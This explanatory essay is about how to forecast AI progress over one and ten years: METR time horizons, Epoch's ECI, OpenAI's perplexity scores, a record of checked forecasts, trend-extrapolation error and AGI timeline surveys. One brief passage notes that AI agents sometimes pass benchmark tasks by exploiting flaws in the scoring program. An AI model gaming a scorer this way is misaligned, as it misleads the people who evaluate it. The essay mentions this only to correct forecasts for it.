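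All four forecasts in the table are also above 16 hours, the range where METR considered its measurements unreliable. With a 120-day doubling time, a model at 12 hours would pass 16 hours in 50 days. Planned Obsolescence reports that METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The longer tasks METR added in November raise the limit of what the suite can measure, but they also change the mix of tasks, so part of any difference between old and new results could come from the test.

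Forecasters could see the same model as a large advance or as no advance, depending on the success rate they require. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record by completing tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes with 50 percent success. At 80 percent success, it managed only 27-minute tasks, about the same as older models.

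An AI agent can sometimes pass a task by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose a model appears to succeed on half of all 12-hour tasks, but cheats on 30 percent of the ones it passes. If METR counts those as failures, the model's success rate at 12 hours falls to 35 percent. If β = 0.6 in METR's success curve and the log-odds of success fall by the same amount at every task length, the horizon drops from 12 hours to about 6, a difference of one doubling, or about four months of progress.

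The type of task matters even more. In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on massive software tasks, estimated that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on work that was easy to check and needed few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be four times longer. On such work, an AI system can write its own tests and keep fixing its program until it passes them, so mistakes rarely ruin the result. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimated that the horizon was a third to a half of METR's figure. A 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would therefore correspond to about 240 hours on the easily checked work and four to six hours on the company tasks.

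### The ECI and perplexity

The ECI was much easier to forecast in 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index, which estimates each model's ability without assuming that ability grows at any particular rate. Forecasters can fit a trend to the scores because no trend was assumed in calculating them.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, estimated that the best score was growing by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months of growth at that rate would bring the score to 166, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

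The ECI therefore showed an ordinary year, while METR found that Anthropic's own index was growing almost twice as fast as before. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, whereas the top end of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. The two trends also follow different models, since Epoch's takes the best from any company and Anthropic's includes models it hasn't released.

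Even a good trend line can give a wrong forecast if releases bunch together. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023 and no later model has led for much more than three months. Any rising trend line drawn in spring 2023 would have been too high for the rest of that year.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent.

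OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores for the company's base models, meaning models before any further training for particular uses. OpenAI tested them on its internal code.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared around that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
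| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects it to be transformative |

Perplexity is attractive for forecasting because a company can test every new model on the same text, whereas benchmarks stop being useful over time. But a forecaster who predicted next year's perplexity exactly still wouldn't know what the model could do. Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear beforehand that models' abilities would appear at the levels they did.

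Perplexity can also miss most progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI developed reasoning models, whose long chains of thought make them far more capable without lowering perplexity. Someone relying on perplexity alone would have thought OpenAI made almost no progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. METR (2025) had already noted this weakness in a pilot study on forecasting AI acceleration.

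Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score can't reach zero, but nobody knows the lowest score possible. If that floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same fall removes a fifth. Pachocki expects that, close to the floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so a flattening curve of scores could be mistaken for a slowdown in progress.

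Comparing companies is hard too. Microsoft's reported score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model can be compared with OpenAI's scores because Microsoft, unlike most other companies, used the same test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. thezvi mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

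The curve shows that OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, after years in which its gains had come mostly from later stages of training. OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore not apply to OpenAI.

### Forecasts that somebody has checked

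People can take account of things that a trend line leaves out, and several groups have tested how well they do it.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports the first year's results. The biggest miss was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system had scored 6.9 percent. Measured in log-odds, AI made nearly four times as much progress on MATH as the forecasters expected. The forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and slightly too low for video recognition. They were too high for the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system still recognises pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

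Within a year, some forecasters had corrected their tendency to underestimate AI progress, and others hadn't. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt found that the crowd on the prediction platform Metaculus did best and that he came a close second, with both well calibrated. AI experts in a separate tournament came next, followed by superforecasters, who probably guessed too low. Hypermind's forecasters came last and again guessed far too low on MMLU.

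More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying a panel of experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and METR's 80% time horizon. In a 2026 report on what the panel expects of AI research, the institute concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Half of the experts gave answers at or above that median, so this doesn't show that every expert is too cautious.

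The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, made the opposite mistake. When it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised. At that pace, the nine months from publication in April to the end of the year brought roughly six months of the scenario's progress. Yet the speed-up in AI research that METR reported in November 2026 came roughly five months earlier than in the scenario.

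AI companies make forecasts too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI more modestly expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

| Forecaster | Date made | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
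| Hypermind | August 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| Hypermind | August 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| Hypermind | August 2021 | Score on altered pictures, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| Machine learning experts | Early 2025 | AI's effect on task time in METR's developer trial | 38% less | 19% more | Too high |
| Amodei | March 2025 | Share of code that AI writes, by September 2025 | 90% | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too high |
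| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | About 75% | Too high |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | AI discoveries in 2026 | Very small | Hundreds of new mathematical results | Too low |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Around 16 hours by May | Probably too low |
| Superforecasters | Before July 2026 | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | Over $100 billion by July | Too low |
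| Greenblatt | Before November 2026 | Speed-up of AI research in 2026 | 1.15–1.3× | About 1.6× from AI at Anthropic | Probably too low |

Some important forecasts can't be checked yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The definition includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI may already meet that standard in mathematics, but METR found that it can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the core of Anthropic's research, which counts against the forecast as a whole.

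### Do experts always underestimate AI?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a common version of the claim, that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This does happen often, but not always, since four of the ten forecasts in the table were too high.

Forecasters seem to underestimate benchmark scores, but they have erred in both directions on practical effects. Experts thought AI would save programmers time when it cost them time, and Amodei was too early on AI-written code, yet revenue beat expectations. One reason may be that customers can start paying for AI immediately but take longer to get much value from it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real applications.

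Adoption, revenue and usefulness therefore need separate forecasts. A company that buys AI for all its staff raises adoption at once and revenue soon after, but its output may not change for a year. That forecasters underestimated revenue is weak evidence that they also underestimated output.

AI progress isn't always faster than the people building it expect, either. The Decoder reports that Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, although he expected significant improvements soon. OpenAI's perplexity scores later supported that expectation.

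**Forecasts of the speed-up.** Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times was probably too low, but it could still turn out to be right. METR's headline figure is much higher, at 1.9 times, but AI's own part of that is only about 1.6 times. The plausible range for AI's part is 1.1 to 2.1 times, which includes all of Greenblatt's range.

His other expectation, that progress would be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, was less accurate. He had reversed it by March, partly because he expected companies to use much more computing power for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He also thought pretraining might improve especially fast in 2026, and OpenAI's scores support this.

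METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. In METR's survey of technical workers, they had also given lower estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects this was because they remembered its finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, that 2025 finding, though sound, may have made them slower to recognise the change in 2026.

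The survey also contains a one-year forecast that nobody can score yet. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. These estimates imply that the multiplier grew by 54 percent in the first year and would grow by only 25 percent in the second. The easiest gains may have come early, but respondents may simply have added an amount similar to the previous year's increase.

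**The choice of questions.** A tally of forecasting errors depends heavily on which questions people ask. New benchmarks usually start with low scores. On a benchmark where AI scores 7 percent, a forecast can be too high by only a few points if progress stops, but too low by as much as 80. At 90 percent, only overestimates can be large. A collection of hard new tests will therefore produce more large underestimates than large overestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

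People also ask few questions about things they don't expect to change. If Steinhardt had chosen four tests of resistance to altered pictures, his contest might have made forecasters look too optimistic about AI. The large misses on MATH and MMLU both came from rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one error than two.

The table is biased toward forecasts that someone found interesting enough to check, and a forecast that came within two points of the result rarely gets an article. Six errors in one direction and four in the other would also be unsurprising even if both directions were equally likely. To establish a general tendency, researchers would need to fix a list of questions in advance and score every answer.

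### What trends miss

Public forecasts usually start from public models, which can be months behind the best ones. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". OpenAI's mathematical results also came from a model that nobody outside the company could use.

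Insiders have the greatest advantage when forecasting over short periods. If a company has finished training a model that it plans to release in three months, its staff already know roughly how good its public models will be by then. Inside knowledge helps less with a forecast a year ahead, because much of the relevant work hasn't happened yet.

Outsiders can look for leading indicators of AI progress, such as how much AI companies' own staff use AI. But OpenAI warns that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with its measures of agent use, because AI research has many other possible bottlenecks.

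A forecast based on trends in one input can miss progress that comes from another. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI improved in 2025 largely without bigger training runs, because developers had learned to train models to reason. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5 to 25 percent during the year. Forecasters who looked only at the size of training runs would have expected a much smaller gain.

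Some advances don't appear in any forecast because nobody thought to ask about them. thezvi draws this lesson from December's unexplained advances in cryptography, and argues that anyone who limits AI to a list of things it will do is starting from a bad premise. A record of scored forecasts omits these cases, so it understates how often AI does something unexpected. It also understates how often AI disappoints, since few people write down which inventions they assume will arrive.

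Forecasting from a trend also assumes that companies keep training and releasing models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August, during which its largest planned run was also on hold. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Yet by early December, according to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model.

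Under the trend formula, if the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 120 days, a complete two-week pause lowers the horizon a year later from 99 hours to 91, and a six-month pause lowers it to about 35. The effect of the two-week pause is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the doubling time, but the effect of the six-month pause is as large as the difference between a fast trend and a slow one.

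These figures assume that all progress stops and that nobody catches up afterwards. In practice, researchers can develop ideas while a training run is on hold, and a rival can take the lead. Delaying a release also holds back public scores without necessarily slowing work inside the company. A forecast of the best public model is therefore more sensitive to one company's safety decisions than a forecast of the best model in existence.

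Calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence than actual pauses. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while METR was still collecting evidence of faster progress at Anthropic. In the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic wrote that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Forecasters should take that statement seriously because companies are legally responsible for what they tell investors.

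Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on a perplexity limit and stay above it until they can better understand and monitor AI's behaviour. He has not specified a limit or a date. If the industry adopted a limit, forecasts would have to allow for pauses, because next year's perplexity would depend on where the limit was and whether companies kept to it, rather than on how fast they could improve their models.

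### What a one-year forecast should state

The forecast "AI will be able to do two weeks of work by next December" is too vague to score. A forecaster could make it testable by specifying METR's November suite, a 50 percent success rate, the best publicly released model and the date of the result, and by counting cheating as failure. She would also need to say what happens if METR changes the suite, for instance that the question becomes void.

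She then needs a range. Suppose her central estimate of the doubling time is 120 days, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 89 and 196 days, and she uses METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as her uncertainty about the starting point. On a logarithmic scale, the two uncertainties are about equally large. Together they give a median time horizon of 99 hours in February 2027, with an 80 percent range of roughly 30 to 300 hours. This range is uncomfortably wide, but narrowing it would require better evidence about the trend or the starting point.

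A forecaster should estimate the probability of a pause separately. She could give 10 percent to an industry-wide pause of six months or more, and make one forecast that assumes the pause and another that assumes none. If the result came in at 35 hours, a scorer could then tell whether she had misjudged technical progress or the likelihood of a pause.

If the forecast is about AI-assisted research, the forecaster should also predict how much of the progress will come from AI's help and name the evidence that would settle the question, such as a comparison of research teams with more and less access to AI.

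## Forecasting ten years ahead

METR's slowest and fastest trend lines differ by a factor of almost five one year ahead, and by a factor of more than five million ten years ahead. The time horizon doubles about 19 times in a decade if each doubling takes 196 days, and 41 times if each takes 89 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, even the slow line reaches an absurd nearly five million hours in 2036, or more than 2,400 years of full-time work for one person.

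Forecasters therefore usually ask when AI will reach some level, rather than what level it will reach by 2036. The slow line reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in early 2030, and the fast line in late 2027. The same difference in slope produces both this two-year gap and the factor of five million, though two years sounds like a much smaller disagreement.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly errors should grow when someone extends a trend. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as taking one step a year. Each step is the average yearly change plus a random shock, and the shocks last. If a shortage makes solar panels 10 percent dearer this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. The forecaster doesn't know the true average change, so she estimates it from the latest *m*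 yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead,

expected squared error = *K*² · (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. (If she also has to estimate *K* from the same short record, the whole expression rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), whatever the distance.)

The τ term comes from the shocks. They partly cancel, so the typical error they produce over ten years is only √10, or about 3.2, times as large as over one year. The τ²/*m* term comes from getting the slope wrong. That error pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so after ten years it is ten times as large.

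METR's chart covers about seven years, which gives six yearly changes. With *m* = 6, the expression in brackets is 1.17 at one year and 26.7 at ten. The typical error grows with the square root of this expression, so it is 4.8 times as large at ten years as at one. Error in the estimated slope accounts for a seventh of the squared error after one year and five-eighths of it after ten. A longer record helps only up to a point, since the typical error still grows 3.6-fold with 33 yearly changes and would grow 3.2-fold even if the forecaster knew the slope exactly.

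Because these errors are on a logarithmic scale, a 4.8-fold increase is larger than it sounds. Someone who is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 after one year would be wrong by a factor of 7 after ten, and someone who is typically wrong by a factor of 2 after one year would be wrong by a factor of 27.

**Testing the formula.** Farmer and Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene, Japanese beer and DNA sequencing. For each past year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that shocks come in runs, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. A version of the formula that allows for runs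 fits well across almost the whole 20 years.

Solar panel prices can illustrate a ten-year forecast in a field with a fairly regular trend. By 2013, the price record covered 33 yearly changes, and panels were getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. If that trend continued, the price in 2023 would be 37 percent of the 2013 price. The typical error in such a forecast is a factor of about 2, so any price between 18 and 76 percent of the 2013 level would have been unremarkable.

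The test makes extending trends look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1970s couldn't have known to leave it out, and for several decades American forecasts of its cost were too low by roughly a factor of three.

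AI may also be harder to forecast than most of these technologies, because the ones that improved fastest had the largest shocks. In the data, *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Even on the slow line, METR's time horizon has grown faster than any cost in the sample fell. If the relationship holds for improvement that fast, which nobody has checked, the typical forecast error after ten years would be a factor of well over 100.

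### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the next ten years will be like the past apart from random shocks. Some of the 53 technologies had breaks in their trends, so the test includes their effect. But none of these technologies did research on its own successors, and few depended on spending growing as fast as AI's.

Suppose companies spend $700 billion a year on AI data centres and increase that by half every year. After ten years they would be spending $40 trillion a year, about a third of what the world produces now. Either the growth in spending slows long before then, or AI makes the economy much larger. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of either could slow AI before a lack of money does. If half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, halting growth in computing power would halve the pace at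 first. The pace would later fall further, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

Feedback from AI to research could instead speed up progress and, if it became self-sustaining, push it far above the old trend. If a forecaster takes both possibilities seriously, her forecast may have two peaks, one for a slowdown and one for an acceleration, with the old trend less likely than either. A wide band around the trend wouldn't show this.

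Political decisions also matter more over a longer period, because governments and companies have more chances to make them. If the chance of an industry-wide pause of at least six months is 10 percent each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A forecaster could then reasonably assume no pause over one year, but not over ten.

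### The record of long-range forecasts

Few researchers have checked how well people forecast technology over long periods. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) contrasts geopolitical forecasting, which has a suggested limit of about five years, with Moore's law, which remained a good guide to chips for nearly 50 years. Vague wording often makes old forecasts impossible to score. But Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, quotes a precise forecast from 1980 that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Population changes slowly, and most of the people alive in 2000 had been born by 1980.

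The best-known list of long-range technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the forecasts, and they judged about 45 percent accurate. The share was about 80 percent in computers and communication, and 50 percent or less in every other field. Kahn and Wiener were right about computers in business and cheap worldwide communication, but wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

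Kahn and Wiener wrote in *The Year 2000* that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts on their main list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether they meant something weaker, perhaps that most of the innovations had a 65 to 90 percent chance. He finds this unlikely because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one, is a probability of 83 percent, so each innovation on the main list should have been more likely than that. He concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

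Kahn and Wiener's score leaves out the inventions they failed to imagine, because a panel can only grade predictions that appear in their book, such as the incorrect one about hibernation.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked whether events happened close to the predicted year. The permitted error was 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that year, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, and longer ones 14 percent.

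This rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A two-year forecast had to be right to within about seven months, while a 20-year forecast could be off by six years. Even so, the longest forecasts did much worse. Forecasts of one to five years and of six to ten years did about equally well, but only because of the larger errors allowed in the second group.

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods best predicted when something would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, as in Albright's study, but the reason was unclear from the data.

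Kott and Perconti's own results are more encouraging. They collected 81 forecasts, made from 1991 to 2000, about the military technology of 2020, and ten senior US Army scientists judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. But the researchers had already removed vague statements, and a forecast counted as entirely true if a tested prototype existed in any technologically developed country. Many AI forecasts concern widespread use, which is much harder to achieve than a prototype.

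**Politics.** *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters were asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. On nuclear weapons, specialists beat both generalists and a simple rule that gave every country the average probability. When specialists gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for generalists. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists, and errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

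The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, and only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The results therefore offer some hope of forecasting the slow-moving things that AI depends on, such as power stations and the number of trained engineers, but much less hope of forecasting what an AI model will be able to do in 2036.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that people don't raise their estimates enough for longer periods. If someone gives an event a 20 percent chance within five years and the risk stays constant, she should give it 36 percent within ten years and 67 percent within 25. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more gave lower figures than this calculation implies. The same habit would lead them to underestimate the chance of an AI pause. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

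### Do people underestimate the long run?

A popular saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, is that people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run effects. If this were a reliable rule, forecasters could lower their one-year forecasts for AI and raise their ten-year ones.

The saying is true if a technology grows exponentially and people expect the same large gain every year. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and doubles every year, and a forecaster expects it to gain 20 points a year. Her forecast is too high for the first seven years, after which the measure has gained 127 points and she expected 140. After eight years it has gained 255 points, compared with her forecast of 160, and after ten years it has gained 1,023, compared with 200. But if the measure levels off at 150, her forecast is too high every year. So whether the saying holds depends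 on whether the growth continues, which is what the forecaster wants to know.

The record doesn't support a general rule that long-range forecasts underestimate progress. Fye and colleagues found that forecast events were as likely to happen earlier than predicted as later. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in the long run in most fields. Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport or medicines would also have expected too much, and considers electronics the one large exception. At horizons above 11 years, Farmer and Lafond's trend forecasts also tended to overestimate progress slightly, though they had few cases that long.

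Recent short-run forecasts for AI don't fit Amara's saying well either. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on several benchmarks a year later, but overestimated its immediate usefulness to programmers. Amara's saying is about effects, so the forecast about usefulness is the fairer test, but it is only one case.

People may find the saying convincing because they remember the technologies that succeeded. The internet disappointed investors in 2001 and then changed most people's lives. Nobody brings up human hibernation, which also disappointed people but never went on to succeed.

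### What today's forecasts depend on

Current forecasts of advanced AI range from next year to the next century, partly because they concern different things.

The AI Futures Project's model extends the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when AI could do all the coding in AI research. It then calculates how much faster research would go, allowing for limited computing power and for ideas that get harder to find. The result depends heavily on the time horizon AI needs to take over the coding, which nobody knows. If the time horizon doubles every 120 days, it would grow from 12 hours to a working year by mid-2028. If automating all the coding required a horizon a thousand times longer than a working year, it would come 3.3 years later. Because AI speeds up its own development in the model, the forecast is also sensitive to new evidence about the speed of progress, which helps to explain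 Lifland's three-year revision after METR's November report.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people, compares the main approaches. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. In the latest survey, it was 2042.

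In 2023 the same researchers gave 2116 as the date for the full automation of labour, 69 years after 2047, their date for machines that could do every task better than people. Some of the gap could reflect the time companies need to adopt new technology. But Sarma and colleagues report that wording can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is more than the move from 2047 to 2042.

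The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying that 80 percent by the 50 percent chance that a median implies gives only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not is later than 2050. The institute's demanding definition requires AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet AI Impacts got an earlier date with a definition that covers every task, so the forecasts must depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. The institute ran its survey in April and May, before the autumn's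 mathematical results and METR's report.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for general AI on the prediction platform Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even for a definition that includes robotics. That implied a date around 2030, but by July 2026 the forecast for the "first general AI system" had moved later, to October 2032. The forecast for "weakly general AI", a less demanding target, was August 2028. Forecasts can change daily, so forecasters can respond quickly to new evidence but can also overreact to it.

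| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, November 2026 | AI outperforms human AI researchers | About 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, latest survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work, if it does so before 2100 | 2047 |
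| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Over the past five years, the dates forecast by surveys, prediction platforms and forecasting models have mostly become earlier. This agreement seems to be weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues think. They treat the methods as independent, but AI researchers, Metaculus forecasters and modelers all read the same news and look at the same METR chart, so one impressive AI model can shift all their forecasts at once.

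In METR's 2025 pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two years, and superforecasters gave 8 percent. That would require a speed-up factor of 3 for two years. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was 1.9, which, if sustained, would bring less than four years' progress in two.

The outcome will be only weak evidence of which group forecasts better. If the acceleration happens, that will be modest evidence in favour of the experts, who gave it a 20 percent chance, 2.5 times the superforecasters' 8 percent. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15, since they gave that outcome a 92 percent chance and the experts gave it 80.

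**Economic growth.** Economists' ten-year projections differ mainly in which tasks they assume AI will do. Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.7 percent over a decade, assuming that the list of tasks barely changes. An economy that would have grown by 2 percent a year would then be 23 percent larger after ten years instead of 22. In the models of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI can take over research, and growth can become explosive. At 30 percent a year, for example, the economy would be nearly 14 times as large after ten years. Economists can't use today's productivity data to choose between these projections, because the projections differ over tasks that AI doesn't do yet.

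### Where the fast and slow views part

Sarma and colleagues find that people who have similar training, work at the same organisations and have the same data often disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether current methods can produce AI with all the necessary abilities, how quickly AI will improve as it takes over research, and how quickly society will adopt it.

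Much of the disagreement about AI's abilities is over whether its skill at easily checked work will carry over to messier work. Greenblatt's estimates from early 2026 imply a time horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked software tasks and about five hours on typical tasks at AI companies. If both horizons double every 120 days, messier work stays less than two years behind. If the horizon for messier work doubles only every 240 days, it takes nearly six years to reach a working year, while the horizon for easily checked work takes about one. Someone with the fast view expects roughly the first pattern. Naam's records from inside AI companies are weak evidence for the second.

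People who expect fast improvement think AI's help will grow faster than research gets harder, while those who expect slow improvement think experiments, chips and human judgement will hold progress back. The evidence from Anthropic covers only one year and is consistent with both views.

People can also expect fast progress in AI but slow effects elsewhere. Someone who thinks AI will outperform researchers by 2028 but that hospitals, courts and factories will take decades to reorganise could accept both Lifland's date and a modest forecast for economic growth in 2036.

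### When a single date does not help

A forecast that gives only a date leaves out the forecaster's reasons. Two forecasters can find out where they disagree by making conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely an outcome is if something else happens. For example, they might agree on how likely AI is to be able to do nearly all remote work by 2036 under each condition they consider, but disagree on how likely those conditions are.

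| What happens by 2030 | Chance of the outcome by 2036 | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps speeding up its own development | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Progress continues at about today's pace | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Chips, power or politics slow it sharply | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| **Overall** | | **53%** | **36%** |

They disagree only about the next few years, so by 2030 they should know who was closer. If progress has slowed sharply by then, both should give the outcome a 20 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for another reason. A government told of a 20 percent risk still doesn't know whether any of its policies would change that risk, so they suggest asking how different investment or diplomatic decisions would change the forecast.

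Ranges matter for similar reasons. Two people could both give 2040 as their median date, while one puts the chance of arrival before 2030 at 2 percent and the other puts it at 20 percent. A government deciding whether to prepare now needs to know which is right, because it may not have time if it waits. Sarma and colleagues compare this to military planning, in which officials prepare for dangerous events without first agreeing on how likely they are.

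Early indicators can narrow the range before the ten years are up. A good indicator has a different probability under the fast view than under the slow view. For example, a forecaster might give each view a 50 percent chance of being right. She might also think AI has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at month-long messy projects by the end of 2028 if the fast view is right, but only a 30 percent chance if the slow view is. If AI does succeed, she should raise the fast view to 73 percent. If it doesn't, she should lower it to 22 percent. She would learn much less from a new record on a mathematics benchmark, because both sides already expect one.

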